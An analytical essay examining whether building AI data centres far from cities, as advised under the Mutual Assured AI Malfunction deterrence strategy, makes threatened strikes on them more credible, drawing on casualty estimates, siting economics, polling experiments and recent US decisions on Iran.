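# Whether building AI data centres in remote places makes military threats against them more usable

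## The proposal to build AI data centres away from cities, and the objection to it

Remote siting means building large AI data centres far from cities. Some strategists recommend it as a precaution against war, because few civilians would die if a rival state bombed or sabotaged such a site. The objection is that governments hesitate to attack partly because they fear killing civilians, and remote siting removes that reason for restraint. It might therefore make threats against data centres easier to believe and attacks on them easier to order.

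The possible targets are AI compute, meaning the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models and the data centres that house and power those chips. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, out of reach of missiles. Data centres have already been attacked. When Iran retaliated for US and Israeli attacks in 2026, its missiles and drones hit Amazon facilities as well as military bases, as the Modern War Institute at West Point recounts.

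### Why a government might attack a rival's AI compute

Most of the strategic writing on this subject concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that would vastly exceed human ability at nearly every cognitive task. A state with a monopoly on it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way round its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a monopoly would most plausibly come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close.

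Promises of good behaviour would not remove this fear. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers whether the United States could commit itself in advance not to use superintelligence against China. He finds it hard to imagine a pledge that would still bind afterwards, since the normal means of international pressure would no longer work on a country so far ahead. (Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the threatening.)

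A state might also fear that its rival will lose control of what it builds. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would endanger every country, including allies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives both a rival's advantage and a rival's misaligned AI (AI whose aims diverge from its makers') as motives for sabotage. It treats a world of mutual sabotage threats as a possible default that could arise without anybody designing it.

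Analysts disagree about how strongly governments feel any of this. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone gets superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of the RAND research institute is more doubtful in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would threaten anyone with defeat, and he reports that Chinese experts do not currently see such a moment coming. Yet people in Washington are discussing attacks too. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes lists sabotage and cyberattack among the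 American options if China pulls ahead, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal to build remotely is part of a larger strategy. In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, or threaten to, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage such bids. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

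They describe the hostile steps open to a worried state as an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers.
3. Overt cyberattack: the attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply and accepts that the victim will notice.
4. Kinetic strikes, that is, attacks by physical force, on the data centres themselves. The authors think that some leaders may contemplate these if milder measures fail, but call them "likely unnecessary".
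5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper argues that states should explain this ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. A data centre's distance from a city makes little difference to spying or hacking, but it matters a great deal at the fourth rung. The advice on siting is therefore a precaution for a step that its proponents do not expect anyone to need.

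Delaney's ladder is longer and more severe. Between cyberattacks and missile strikes he places unattributed physical sabotage and the assassination of leading researchers. Above missile strikes he places nuclear attacks, first on AI infrastructure and finally high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continent. Each step is much less likely than the one below it. If China does fear disempowerment, he estimates about a 60 per cent chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through some such action, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplied by his 70 per cent for the fear itself, these give roughly a one-in-four chance that the dynamic takes hold, most of it presumably from the lower rungs.

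Deterrence means dissuading another party from an unwanted act. The act that would trigger a response is called the red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a threat as a credible commitment to impose a cost when someone crosses a red line. A threat is credible to the degree that the threatened party believes the threatener would carry it out. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gains of the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Mutual Assured Destruction works by punishment, while MAIM works mainly by denial, since the racing state stands to lose the AI project itself.

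Whether MAIM is preemptive or preventive is more contentious. A preemptive attack is meant to stop an attack that seems imminent, whereas a preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but the original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", and Mazarr calls the whole arrangement a threat of preventive war. By the ordinary definitions, Mazarr seems closer to the truth in most cases, because a half-finished training run is not an imminent attack. Someone who believes that an intelligence recursion would give whoever achieved it control of the world within months might reasonably answer that waiting until an attack was imminent in the usual sense would be waiting too long.

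### City avoidance

As one way to keep a MAIM regime stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to build large AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack on them would not catch cities in the crossfire. They write that the superpowers of the nuclear era followed a similar principle of "city avoidance", deliberately putting missile silos and command facilities far from large population centres. The Intercept (2026) has also drawn this comparison.

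*Superintelligence Strategy* gives no other reason for building away from cities, and it does not consider whether doing so would make anyone more willing to attack. Elsewhere, it warns that an AI compound in the desert would be easy to observe and "vulnerable to preemptive attack". The warning is meant for governments tempted to seek superintelligence alone, so it does not contradict the siting advice. Under MAIM, each side is supposed to be able to see and damage the other's projects. But the warning does show that the paper recognises an isolated site as an inviting target when it considers the builder's position.

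Delaney is more open that this advice is meant to make sabotage tolerable. He suggests that those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence build data centres apart from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that a rival could sabotage them with less loss of life and a lower risk of escalation. He also recommends against pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can break in through the network has less need of missiles. For those who would rather the United States race, he instead recommends hardening the data centres, spreading training across many sites and committing to severe retaliation.

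So the advice is conditional, but retellings tend to omit the condition. In the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Sebastien Laye lists placement away from civilian areas among the requirements of a MAIM regime without stating the condition.

### The objection

Delaney's reasons for remote siting, less loss of life and less risk of escalation, are also reductions in the price of attacking. The objection starts from there. Laid out as a chain, it makes five claims:

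1. Remote siting reduces the number of civilians whom an attacker expects to kill.
2. Expected civilian deaths hold governments back, so with fewer of them restraint weakens.
3. When carrying out a threat costs less, the other side has more reason to believe it.
4. Governments that can strike cheaply, and whose threats people believe, will end up striking more often.
5. More strikes mean more chances of a wider war, in which far more people could die than remote siting had spared.

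Civilian deaths are only one of the consequences that an attacker considers, and perhaps not the most important. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, points out that attacks on AI projects might be deterrable. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would probably provoke a stronger response than a cyberattack. Delaney adds that the United States could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. If fear of nuclear war is nearly all that restrains an attacker, moving the data centre away from the suburbs changes little. The objection that remote sites make threats more usable therefore holds only if civilian deaths matter substantially to the attacker in themselves, or if they make the other consequences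 worse, for instance because a victim with thousands of dead citizens would be under heavier pressure to retaliate.

A usable threat is one whose maker could accept the consequences of carrying it out, so that others believe it and it may in fact be carried out. How believable a threat is depends on the judgment of the threatened government, while how easy it is to carry out depends on the consequences for the attacker. The two usually rise together, but not always. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little behind them, and that Washington might therefore take a sincere threat for a bluff. In that case remote siting would make an attack easier to carry out without making the warning more persuasive, which is the worst combination. The third claim in the chain is also not always needed, because a government that never threatens anyone may still be tempted to attack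 an isolated target.

A search found no author who makes this objection about AI compute in particular. Critics of MAIM come close to it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that states watching each other for a moment to attack could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts the risk of escalation as a substantive downside of deterring AI development by sabotage, but leaves open whether an unrestrained race would carry a greater risk of nuclear war. Neither criticism depends on where the data centres are. The objection instead combines older arguments about other weapons and targets: the Cold War dispute over whether smaller nuclear weapons, being more believable as threats, were also more likely to be fired; the complaint that armed drones make it too easy to use force; and the debate over preventive strikes on nuclear facilities.

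### The reply

Defenders of remote siting can accept that it makes threats more usable and argue that this is an advantage, because deterrence fails when nobody believes the threat. A government that could stop a rival's project only by killing thousands of city dwellers might well not do it, and the rival, knowing this, would continue towards superintelligence. If the site is isolated, the threat becomes believable and the rival has a reason to stop or negotiate, so on this view the threat would seldom have to be carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as stabilising in these general terms, but they do not mention siting.

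The reply also covers cases in which deterrence fails. A state that believes its survival is at stake may attack whether or not civilians live nearby, and in that case building far from cities saves lives without making the attack more likely. It may also help to stop the fighting. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time for a settlement, and a strike that killed almost nobody would leave more room for one than a strike on a suburb. The objection, for its part, implies that if nearby civilians protect a data centre, they should be kept there. Few people would want to defend that, and some of MAIM's critics, including Mazarr, and Frelinger and Mueller in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), look for safety in resilience rather than in threats.

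Much of the disagreement depends on how the threatened state responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 90 per cent chance of continuing to race when it thinks an attack unlikely, and that its rival attacks a racing state 20 per cent of the time. The chance of an attack is then 18 per cent. If remote siting raises the rival's rate of attack to 60 per cent, an attack becomes less likely only if the chance of racing falls below 30 per cent. If fear of an attack cuts the chance of racing to 20 per cent, the chance of an attack falls to 12 per cent and the reply is right. If it cuts the chance of racing only to 50 per cent, the chance of an attack rises to 30 per cent and the objection is right.

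There are reasons to doubt that a racing state would give way so readily. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote and respond to, argue that a state loses essentially as much by stopping as by being attacked, since it loses its programme either way, so it may as well carry on and hope. The arithmetic also holds only if a state that stops is safe. That depends on assurance, the threatener's promise not to attack a state that complies, which is harder to trust when anyone could destroy the target while killing few people. Remote siting could also make attacks more frequent and still save lives, provided that each attack killed few people and none led to a larger war.

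## How many people a strike on a data centre would kill

Both the advice to build remotely and the objection to it assume that a kinetic strike on a data centre in a city would kill many civilians and a strike on a remote one would kill few. The toll includes people on the site during the strike, people who live or work nearby, and people harmed later because they have lost electricity, water, hospital systems or cloud services (computing that organisations rent over the internet). Moving a data centre away from a city protects the neighbours but not the workforce. It helps people who depend on the site's services only if the move also changes what the site shares with the public.

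### People on the site

A finished data centre employs few people for its size. The first campus of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. Texas Standard reported a journalist's estimate of about 300 permanent jobs there, roughly as many as at a Walmart supercentre, and Gizmodo had earlier reported a plan for only 57. Some newer projects would employ more people. Meta plans about 1,000 permanent jobs at Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and the Albuquerque Journal reports up to 1,500 at Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Data centres run day and night, so staff work in shifts and only a fraction of them would be present at any one time.

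Construction workers greatly outnumber operating staff. About 6,000 people were working at Abilene when Texas Standard covered it. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) cites Oracle's figures of some 8,000 people and 20 million hours of work. The 8,000 counts everyone who has worked there, so it overstates attendance on any one day. Crews began clearing the land in mid-2024. Spread over the next two years, 20 million hours is an average of about 1,100 people at work at any moment, day or night, and the number must have been well above that in the busiest periods.

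Other large sites have comparable workforces. *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos in small town* (Goldman, 2026) put the number of workers connected to Hyperion at about 3,700 in March 2026. Meta has since enlarged the project, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a peak of 7,500 workers. According to NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk's xAI Economic Growth Claims*, the AI company xAI told reporters that an average of 1,600 people had worked on its Colossus campus in Memphis over eighteen months.

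A strike on a large campus could kill builders as well as permanent staff, because companies open these campuses one building at a time and construction continues after the first chips are running. At any one building, the builders mostly leave before the chips arrive, since chips usually come at the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images and company statements, dates the first working building on the Abilene campus to September 2025. A year later Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI expected the last two by November 2026. Construction crews have therefore shared the site with working AI chips for more than a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a second, larger campus being built 20 kilometres away, so builders will probably stay in the area after Abilene is complete. Epoch AI's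 *Meta Hyperion* puts the start of Hyperion's first phase in early 2028, and KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports that the full permanent staff will not be in place until 2036.

### People nearby

The number of neighbours differs much more from site to site. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, trains its chatbot Grok at Colossus 2, in the Memphis neighbourhood of Whitehaven. The Memphis Flyer describes a house a few hundred yards away. Colossus 2's power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, a residents' coalition counts at least 10 schools, three daycares and 27 churches within two miles of the plant. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* gives six schools within the same distance. Earthjustice is suing the company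 and has no motive to undercount, so its lower figure may be safer. Neither source counts residents, but an area with that many schools must have thousands.

Hyperion stands among soybean and cotton fields. Meta (2026) gives the community's population as 20,000, but that figure covers the whole parish, the Louisiana equivalent of a county, and only some of those people live near the site. Some people are nearby, however. WWNO's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) reports that an elementary school closed its playground after crashes on the roads to the site rose by more than 600 per cent.

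The project has also brought new residents to the area. Goldman describes a 130-acre housing complex for workers near the site, with more than 300 pitches for motorhomes. She found two motorhome parks under construction, with room for up to 700 vehicles in total, on a dead-end road that until recently had eight houses.

Abilene falls between these cases. It is a city of roughly 125,000 people, far from any larger one, with Stargate on its outskirts. Whether that counts as remote is a matter of judgement, and national statistics do not settle it. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) found that 87 per cent of working American data centres are in urban areas, while 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 per cent of 4,283 American data centres are in metropolitan or micropolitan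 areas, meaning cities and towns with their surroundings.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Metropolitan areas include whole counties, even their farmland, whereas Seets and Radde used the Census Bureau's definition of rural. The Daily Yonder points out that this definition includes the thinly populated outskirts of metropolitan counties, so many "rural" data centres are a short drive from a suburb. Both counts also include thousands of ordinary data centres that no government would attack over AI.

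Because the old urban sites remain in use, the rural boom increases the number of people living near data centres. Seets and Radde calculate that 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of a working data centre and that planned ones will raise the share to 42 per cent. Jacobson (2026) finds a similar pattern for schools in *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center*.

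All these examples are American, so they are a poor guide to how many people a strike would kill at Stargate's campus in the United Arab Emirates or at Chinese data centres in places such as Inner Mongolia. Estimates for those sites would need separate counts of the people who work there and live nearby.

### Why companies build where they do

Companies choose sites mainly for electricity, and above all for how soon they can get it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre. A one-year delay cost it about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity cost less, about $441 million.

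The same preference for speed can lead companies to build inside or outside cities. Musk's company wanted a vacant factory because, he said, building from scratch could take up to two years. It put the first Colossus in a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis, in an industrial park that already had power lines. The NYU Tandon researchers found that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of where data centres are, and that closed coal plants near cities attract new data centres because their grid connections remain. Hyperion needed thousands of acres, which Louisiana could offer because it had spent two decades trying to sell the same farmland to industry.

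A data centre that answers questions from the public benefits from being near users and good network connections, because this reduces latency, the delay between a user's request and the reply. Latency hardly matters for a data centre that trains a model over weeks or months. Training campuses can therefore go wherever there is power, and many are moving to the countryside for reasons unrelated to war. A government that wanted remote siting would often be asking companies to do what they already intend. Where a city offers power sooner, though, building remotely would mean a delay that costs them hundreds of millions of dollars.

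Speed can also outweigh military risk. Iran's military has publicly threatened the Stargate campus in the Emirates, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects there take about 22 months, the shortest time among the ten countries they studied.

### A worked example

The example below compares two data centres of the same size, one in a city and one in the countryside. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real weapon or site.

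- Each has 100 staff present when the strike comes, without warning.
- 20,000 people are within a mile of the urban site and 200 within a mile of the remote one.
- The strike kills one in ten of the people on the site and one in a hundred of those within a mile.
- Both serve the same customers, and 50 people die later because those services fail.
- If the site is half built, it also has 4,000 builders. Half are at work when the strike comes, and the other half are in lodgings within a mile.

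| Deaths | Urban, finished | Remote, finished | Urban, half built | Remote, half built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the site | 10 | 10 | 210 | 210 |
| Nearby | 200 | 2 | 220 | 22 |
| Later | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 260 | 62 | 480 | 282 |

Remote siting saves 198 lives whether or not the site is finished. That is about three-quarters of the people a strike would kill at a finished site in the city, but about two-fifths of those it would kill at a half-built one. A strike on a half-built remote site still kills 282 people, more than a strike on a finished site in the city. A government that would hesitate to kill 260 people in a suburb would presumably also hesitate to kill 282 in a remote area. So if the objection is right that distance removes a restraint, it applies mainly to finished campuses, and some of the largest will not be finished for years.

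The result depends most on the share of neighbours the strike kills. If it kills one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the toll at the finished urban site falls from 260 to 80, and the toll at the finished remote site falls to about 60. Building at the remote site then saves only about 20 lives. As strikes become more accurate, distance makes less difference to the neighbours' safety and to the attacker's reluctance to strike.

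A warning might also leave a remote site nearly empty by the time of the strike, because a few contractors can send a workforce home more easily than a city can evacuate a neighbourhood. The 50 later deaths would then make up most of the toll.

### Power plants and public services

Those later deaths are the hardest part to estimate, and a round figure of 50 implies more certainty than anyone has. When Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, banks and payment platforms lost digital services, according to the Modern War Institute. Interrupted payments seldom kill anyone, but losing a hospital's records, or electricity during a heatwave, might. The toll depends on which services the site provides and which ones, such as electricity, it shares with the public, and distance from a city is a poor guide to either.

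The death toll would depend partly on whether a strike cut off electricity to homes. The plant in Southaven exists to power Colossus 2, so homes would not lose power if it stopped, although a strike on the plant itself would endanger the houses around it. In Louisiana, Meta is paying for seven new gas plants, but they will belong to Entergy Louisiana, which also supplies the public. A strike on the data centre alone would leave Entergy with spare electricity, because its largest new customer would have stopped using it. Damage to the generating plants or the lines around them could cut off households far from Holly Ridge, the village beside the site, and so cause deaths in towns that the planners had meant to keep out of danger by building remotely.

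A nuclear power station next to a data centre would make a strike more dangerous, because a release of radioactive material could harm people much farther away than planners expected. Amazon owns a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Meta's Hyperion data centre has a less direct link to nuclear power. Entergy's agreement with Meta covers "potential nuclear development", but the only project that Louisiana Economic Development names is an increase in output at Waterford 3, an existing reactor in the south of the state. Reactors tend to stand away from large cities, so a developer looking for plentiful power in a quiet place may well build beside one. The expected civilian toll of a strike there could be small, but the worst case could be enormous, and a cautious attacker might give more weight to that possibility.

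Some sites train models and serve customers at once, which makes them harder to treat as isolated laboratories. SpaceXAI trains Grok at Colossus 2. According to Scientific American, it also rents capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a rival AI company, for $1.25 billion a month, and the Pentagon has a contract for its AI. An attacker trying to stop one training run would also interrupt service to all of these users. Moving such a site to a desert would make its neighbours safer but would not protect its users. Only separating training from public services would protect them, and companies could do that without moving the site.

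### Espionage and cyberattack

A data centre's location matters much less on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder. Spying on what a company is training, or sabotaging it from inside, requires access to people, files or networks, and location makes little difference to that. A cyberattack that shuts down a data centre kills nobody immediately, wherever the data centre is. Any deaths come later, from lost services, and depend on who was using the site. An attack on a power supply that the data centre shares with a city puts the city at risk, even if the two are far apart.

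Physical sabotage without missiles is a partial exception, because a fire or explosion could spread to houses next door. Distance from cities would matter again if a rival escalated from conventional strikes to using nuclear weapons on the data centres themselves, but not if it exploded one high in the atmosphere or attacked other targets.

Building data centres in remote places can therefore make a threat to bomb them more usable, but it makes almost no difference to a threat to hack them. If China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, as Delaney expects, the early stages of a crisis would be much the same wherever the data centres were. Their location would start to matter once those milder measures had failed and a government was deciding whether to go further.

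## Whether expected civilian deaths hold governments back

The objection to remote siting needs more than a lower death toll. Governments must also care about the difference enough to refrain from a strike that they would otherwise order. They have several possible reasons to care:

- Conscience: a leader may not want to kill people who have done nothing to deserve it.
- Domestic opinion: voters may turn against a leader who kills many foreign civilians.
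- Allies and reputation: friendly governments may withdraw their help, and others may condemn the attack.
- Military procedure: officers estimate civilian deaths before a strike, and a high estimate may send the plan to lawyers or to a more senior official.
- Fear of revenge: the victim may retaliate harder if many of its citizens have died.

Moving a data centre out of a city weakens all of these reasons, but probably weakens fear of revenge the least, because a government that has lost billions of dollars' worth of chips has a motive to hit back even if nobody died.

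### What voters tolerate

Researchers know most about domestic opinion because they can run experiments on it. For *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, Johns and Davies surveyed 2,072 Americans and 2,628 Britons in 2010. They described a possible military action to each person and randomly varied the number of civilian deaths, so they could attribute differences in average support between groups to that number. In all four experiments, two run in both countries and two only in Britain, people were less willing to back the action or call it justified when more civilians died.

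One of the experiments is close to the case of AI compute because it measured support for air strikes to set back Iran's nuclear programme. Support fell noticeably when expected civilian deaths rose from 50 to 500, stayed roughly level up to 5,000, and fell again at 50,000. In the worked example above, a strike on a finished data centre killed 260 people in a city and 62 in the countryside. Both figures lie in the range where support was falling, so remote siting might lead most voters to tolerate a strike that many would dislike if the data centre were in a city.

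Johns and Davies also told some respondents that the strikes would delay Iran by ten years and others that they would delay it by only one. The longer delay did not make people more tolerant of civilian deaths. The number of deaths affected support more than the wording did, and average support did not change when the text used "ordinary Iranians" instead of "civilian casualties".

The effects were fairly modest, however. In an experiment on air strikes against a fictional state's weapons facilities, British respondents reacted almost the same way to 100 civilian deaths as to no mention of deaths. In another, Johns and Davies gave each British respondent an estimate of deaths, ranging from 5 to 5,000, among either British troops or foreign civilians. Each step up their ten-step scale reduced support nearly twice as much when the dead were British troops, although the difference was only borderline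 significant. Support began to slip at around 100 civilian deaths and declined slowly after that.

Real events suggest an even weaker effect. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a shelter at Amiriyah in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. Johns and Davies cite a poll in which 92 per cent of Americans had heard about the bombing, yet support for the war did not fall. News reports often dispute or leave out the number of civilian dead, which is what swayed people in the experiments. An attacker that hit a data centre in a closed military zone could presumably dispute the number too.

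### When the attacker's own soldiers are at risk

Americans accept far more civilian deaths when a strike would spare their own troops. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave respondents a mock news story modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, as many as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States can then fight a ground war that would kill about 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on Iranian civilians (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). Sagan reported that 60 per cent of respondents supported a bomb that killed 100,000 people, and almost 60 per cent supported one that killed two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

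Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the scenario in the autumn of 2024 with 2,957 American adults, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. They varied the number of American soldiers the bomb would save from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention military deaths. On average, about 32 per cent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, which is less support than Sagan and Valentino found. That may be partly because Slovic and colleagues asked people which course they would choose, whereas Sagan and Valentino's headline figures are for approval.

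Support for using the bomb depended heavily on the number of American soldiers at risk. When the story did not mention military deaths, about one person in seven chose to use the bomb, whether it would kill 100,000 people or two million. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50 per cent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 and 36 per cent chose the one that would kill two million. Multiplying the civilian toll by twenty therefore reduced support by 14 percentage points in the second case and not at all in the first.

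In this study, the civilian toll mattered more as the stakes rose, at least up to 40,000 soldiers at risk. When little was at stake, most people refused to use the bomb whatever the toll. As the stakes rose, some of them accepted 100,000 deaths but still rejected two million. The objection to remote siting is about people like these, who would order a strike if it killed fewer people.

Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues let everyone choose between the two strikes and the ground war. Among people who had at first seen only the two-million option, total support for using the bomb rose once the smaller strike was also available. Among people who had started with the smaller strike, total support hardly changed (from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent). So offering a less deadly attack can persuade some people to attack who would otherwise have refused. A government considering a strike on AI compute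 would probably have such a choice, because companies are building in the countryside while older urban sites stay open. Bombing a remote campus may look moderate compared with bombing a suburb.

These surveys are limited evidence about data centres. A nuclear bomb on a city would kill thousands of times more people than a conventional strike on a campus, and many people object to nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to the death toll. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans' attitudes to nuclear use depended largely on military usefulness, and that those who opposed it mainly feared setting a precedent. The surveys' respondents were also all American, whereas Delaney's likely attacker is China, whose leaders do not face competitive national elections.

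### Two decisions about Iran

The best-known case of a leader holding back because of expected deaths is from June 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump gave the Pentagon permission to prepare retaliatory strikes, then called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next morning that he had asked how many people would die, a general had answered 150, and he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due (Fortune, 2019). He thought killing that many people over a drone would be disproportionate.

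Other accounts cast doubt on part of this story. Officials cited by the NZ Herald said Trump had received the Pentagon's estimate of up to 150 casualties earlier that day, and that he also asked about other risks in the final meeting. Three people told The Daily Beast that he had approved the preparations knowing that dozens or more Iranians might die. If so, the estimate was not a last-minute surprise, and he may have had other reasons for changing his mind.

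The best evidence that the deaths mattered comes from John Bolton, then the national security adviser, who wanted the strikes and later wrote that he had never seen a president do anything as irrational as calling them off. In a memoir passage quoted in The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, Trump said "Too many body bags" and again called the attack disproportionate. Bolton had no obvious motive to make Trump look humane, so Trump very probably did give this reason in private too.

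It is harder to tell whether Trump acted out of conscience or politics, and it may have been both. Small Wars Journal carries a report that he reminded confidants that the dead Iranians would have had families. He also told people that voters would care more about the casualties than about the cost of the drone, roughly $130 million. He complained that his advisers wanted to push the country into a war, which suggests he was reluctant to begin with.

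None of these accounts describes the 150 as civilians. Some, perhaps most, would have been soldiers at the three sites. The case therefore shows that a leader can hesitate over deaths of any kind, including deaths at the target, which remote siting does not prevent.

The same president made a different choice in January 2026, when he held back from attacking Iran during its crackdown on protesters. Human rights groups estimate that the Iranian government killed more than 3,000 people in the crackdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts the operation he was considering with the "one and done" operations he had ordered before, such as the seizure of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A former official said this one would be "messier". A leader who prefers "one and done" operations may well find an isolated data centre an attractive target, because a strike on it looks quick and contained.

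Six weeks later Trump ordered a much larger attack on Iran. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), the attack followed months of pressure from Israel's prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, and a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room. Newswav, summarising a New York Times account, reports that Vice President Vance warned Trump of mass casualties and told him that many of his voters might see the war as a betrayal. Several advisers said Trump had effectively made up his mind by then.

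Trump heard warnings about deaths and about voters and went ahead anyway. In an April letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) put confirmed civilian deaths in the war at more than 1,700. The most likely explanation for the difference from 2019 is that he expected to gain much more. In 2019 he was responding to the loss of a drone, whereas in 2026 he hoped to settle a long conflict with Iran. Other things had also changed, including his advisers and the Israeli pressure, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that leaders weigh deaths against what they expect to achieve and have no fixed limit.

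### Estimates, thresholds and lawyers

American planners estimate how many civilians a planned strike will kill, and in several wars commanders have set a casualty threshold above which an officer may not approve the strike alone. Such a threshold usually passes the decision to someone more senior rather than forbidding the strike. That person may know more about the political consequences and will have to answer for them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them.

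If planners applied the Iraq threshold to the worked example and counted only people the weapons would kill directly, a strike on the finished urban data centre, which would kill 210 people, would need Rumsfeld's signature, but one on the finished remote data centre, which would kill 12, would not. In a counter-insurgency with hundreds of strikes a month, that difference could matter a great deal, because officers could strike without asking. It matters much less for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival, which a head of government would have to approve however few people it killed. There the estimate is useful mainly because it gives the leader a number to consider, as it did in 2019.

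Procedure also depends on the government it is meant to restrain, so a leader who is determined to attack can remove much of the restraint beforehand. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon was close to putting a plan to reduce civilian deaths into practice when Trump officials sidelined it in 2025, and that experts saw limited scrutiny of attack plans during the war with Iran. According to Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers whom he saw as potential "roadblocks". In their letter, the senators complain of the same weakening. They list a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 175 children and teachers, among the incidents for which the United States was or may have been responsible.

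### Allies and retaliation

American governments have long worried about what allies would think. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt it was just. In his own experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz described a nuclear attack and varied which country carried it out. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported the attack, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out than when their own government did. Foreign opinion may be more forgiving than NSC-68 predicted. But Schwartz points out that none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons.

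Governments also advertise their restraint, which suggests they see some value in being known for it. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* cites Barack Obama's claim that the campaign against the Islamic State was the most precise in history. Such a reputation can make a careless strike more embarrassing, but it can also make the next strike easier to defend.

Allies have more influence when the attacker's choices endanger them. In May 2026 Trump paused a planned attack on Iran, and American officials told Axios (*Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack*, 2026) that Gulf leaders had urged him to give negotiations another chance. Their countries were within range of Iranian missiles and drones, and Iranian civilian deaths were probably not their main concern.

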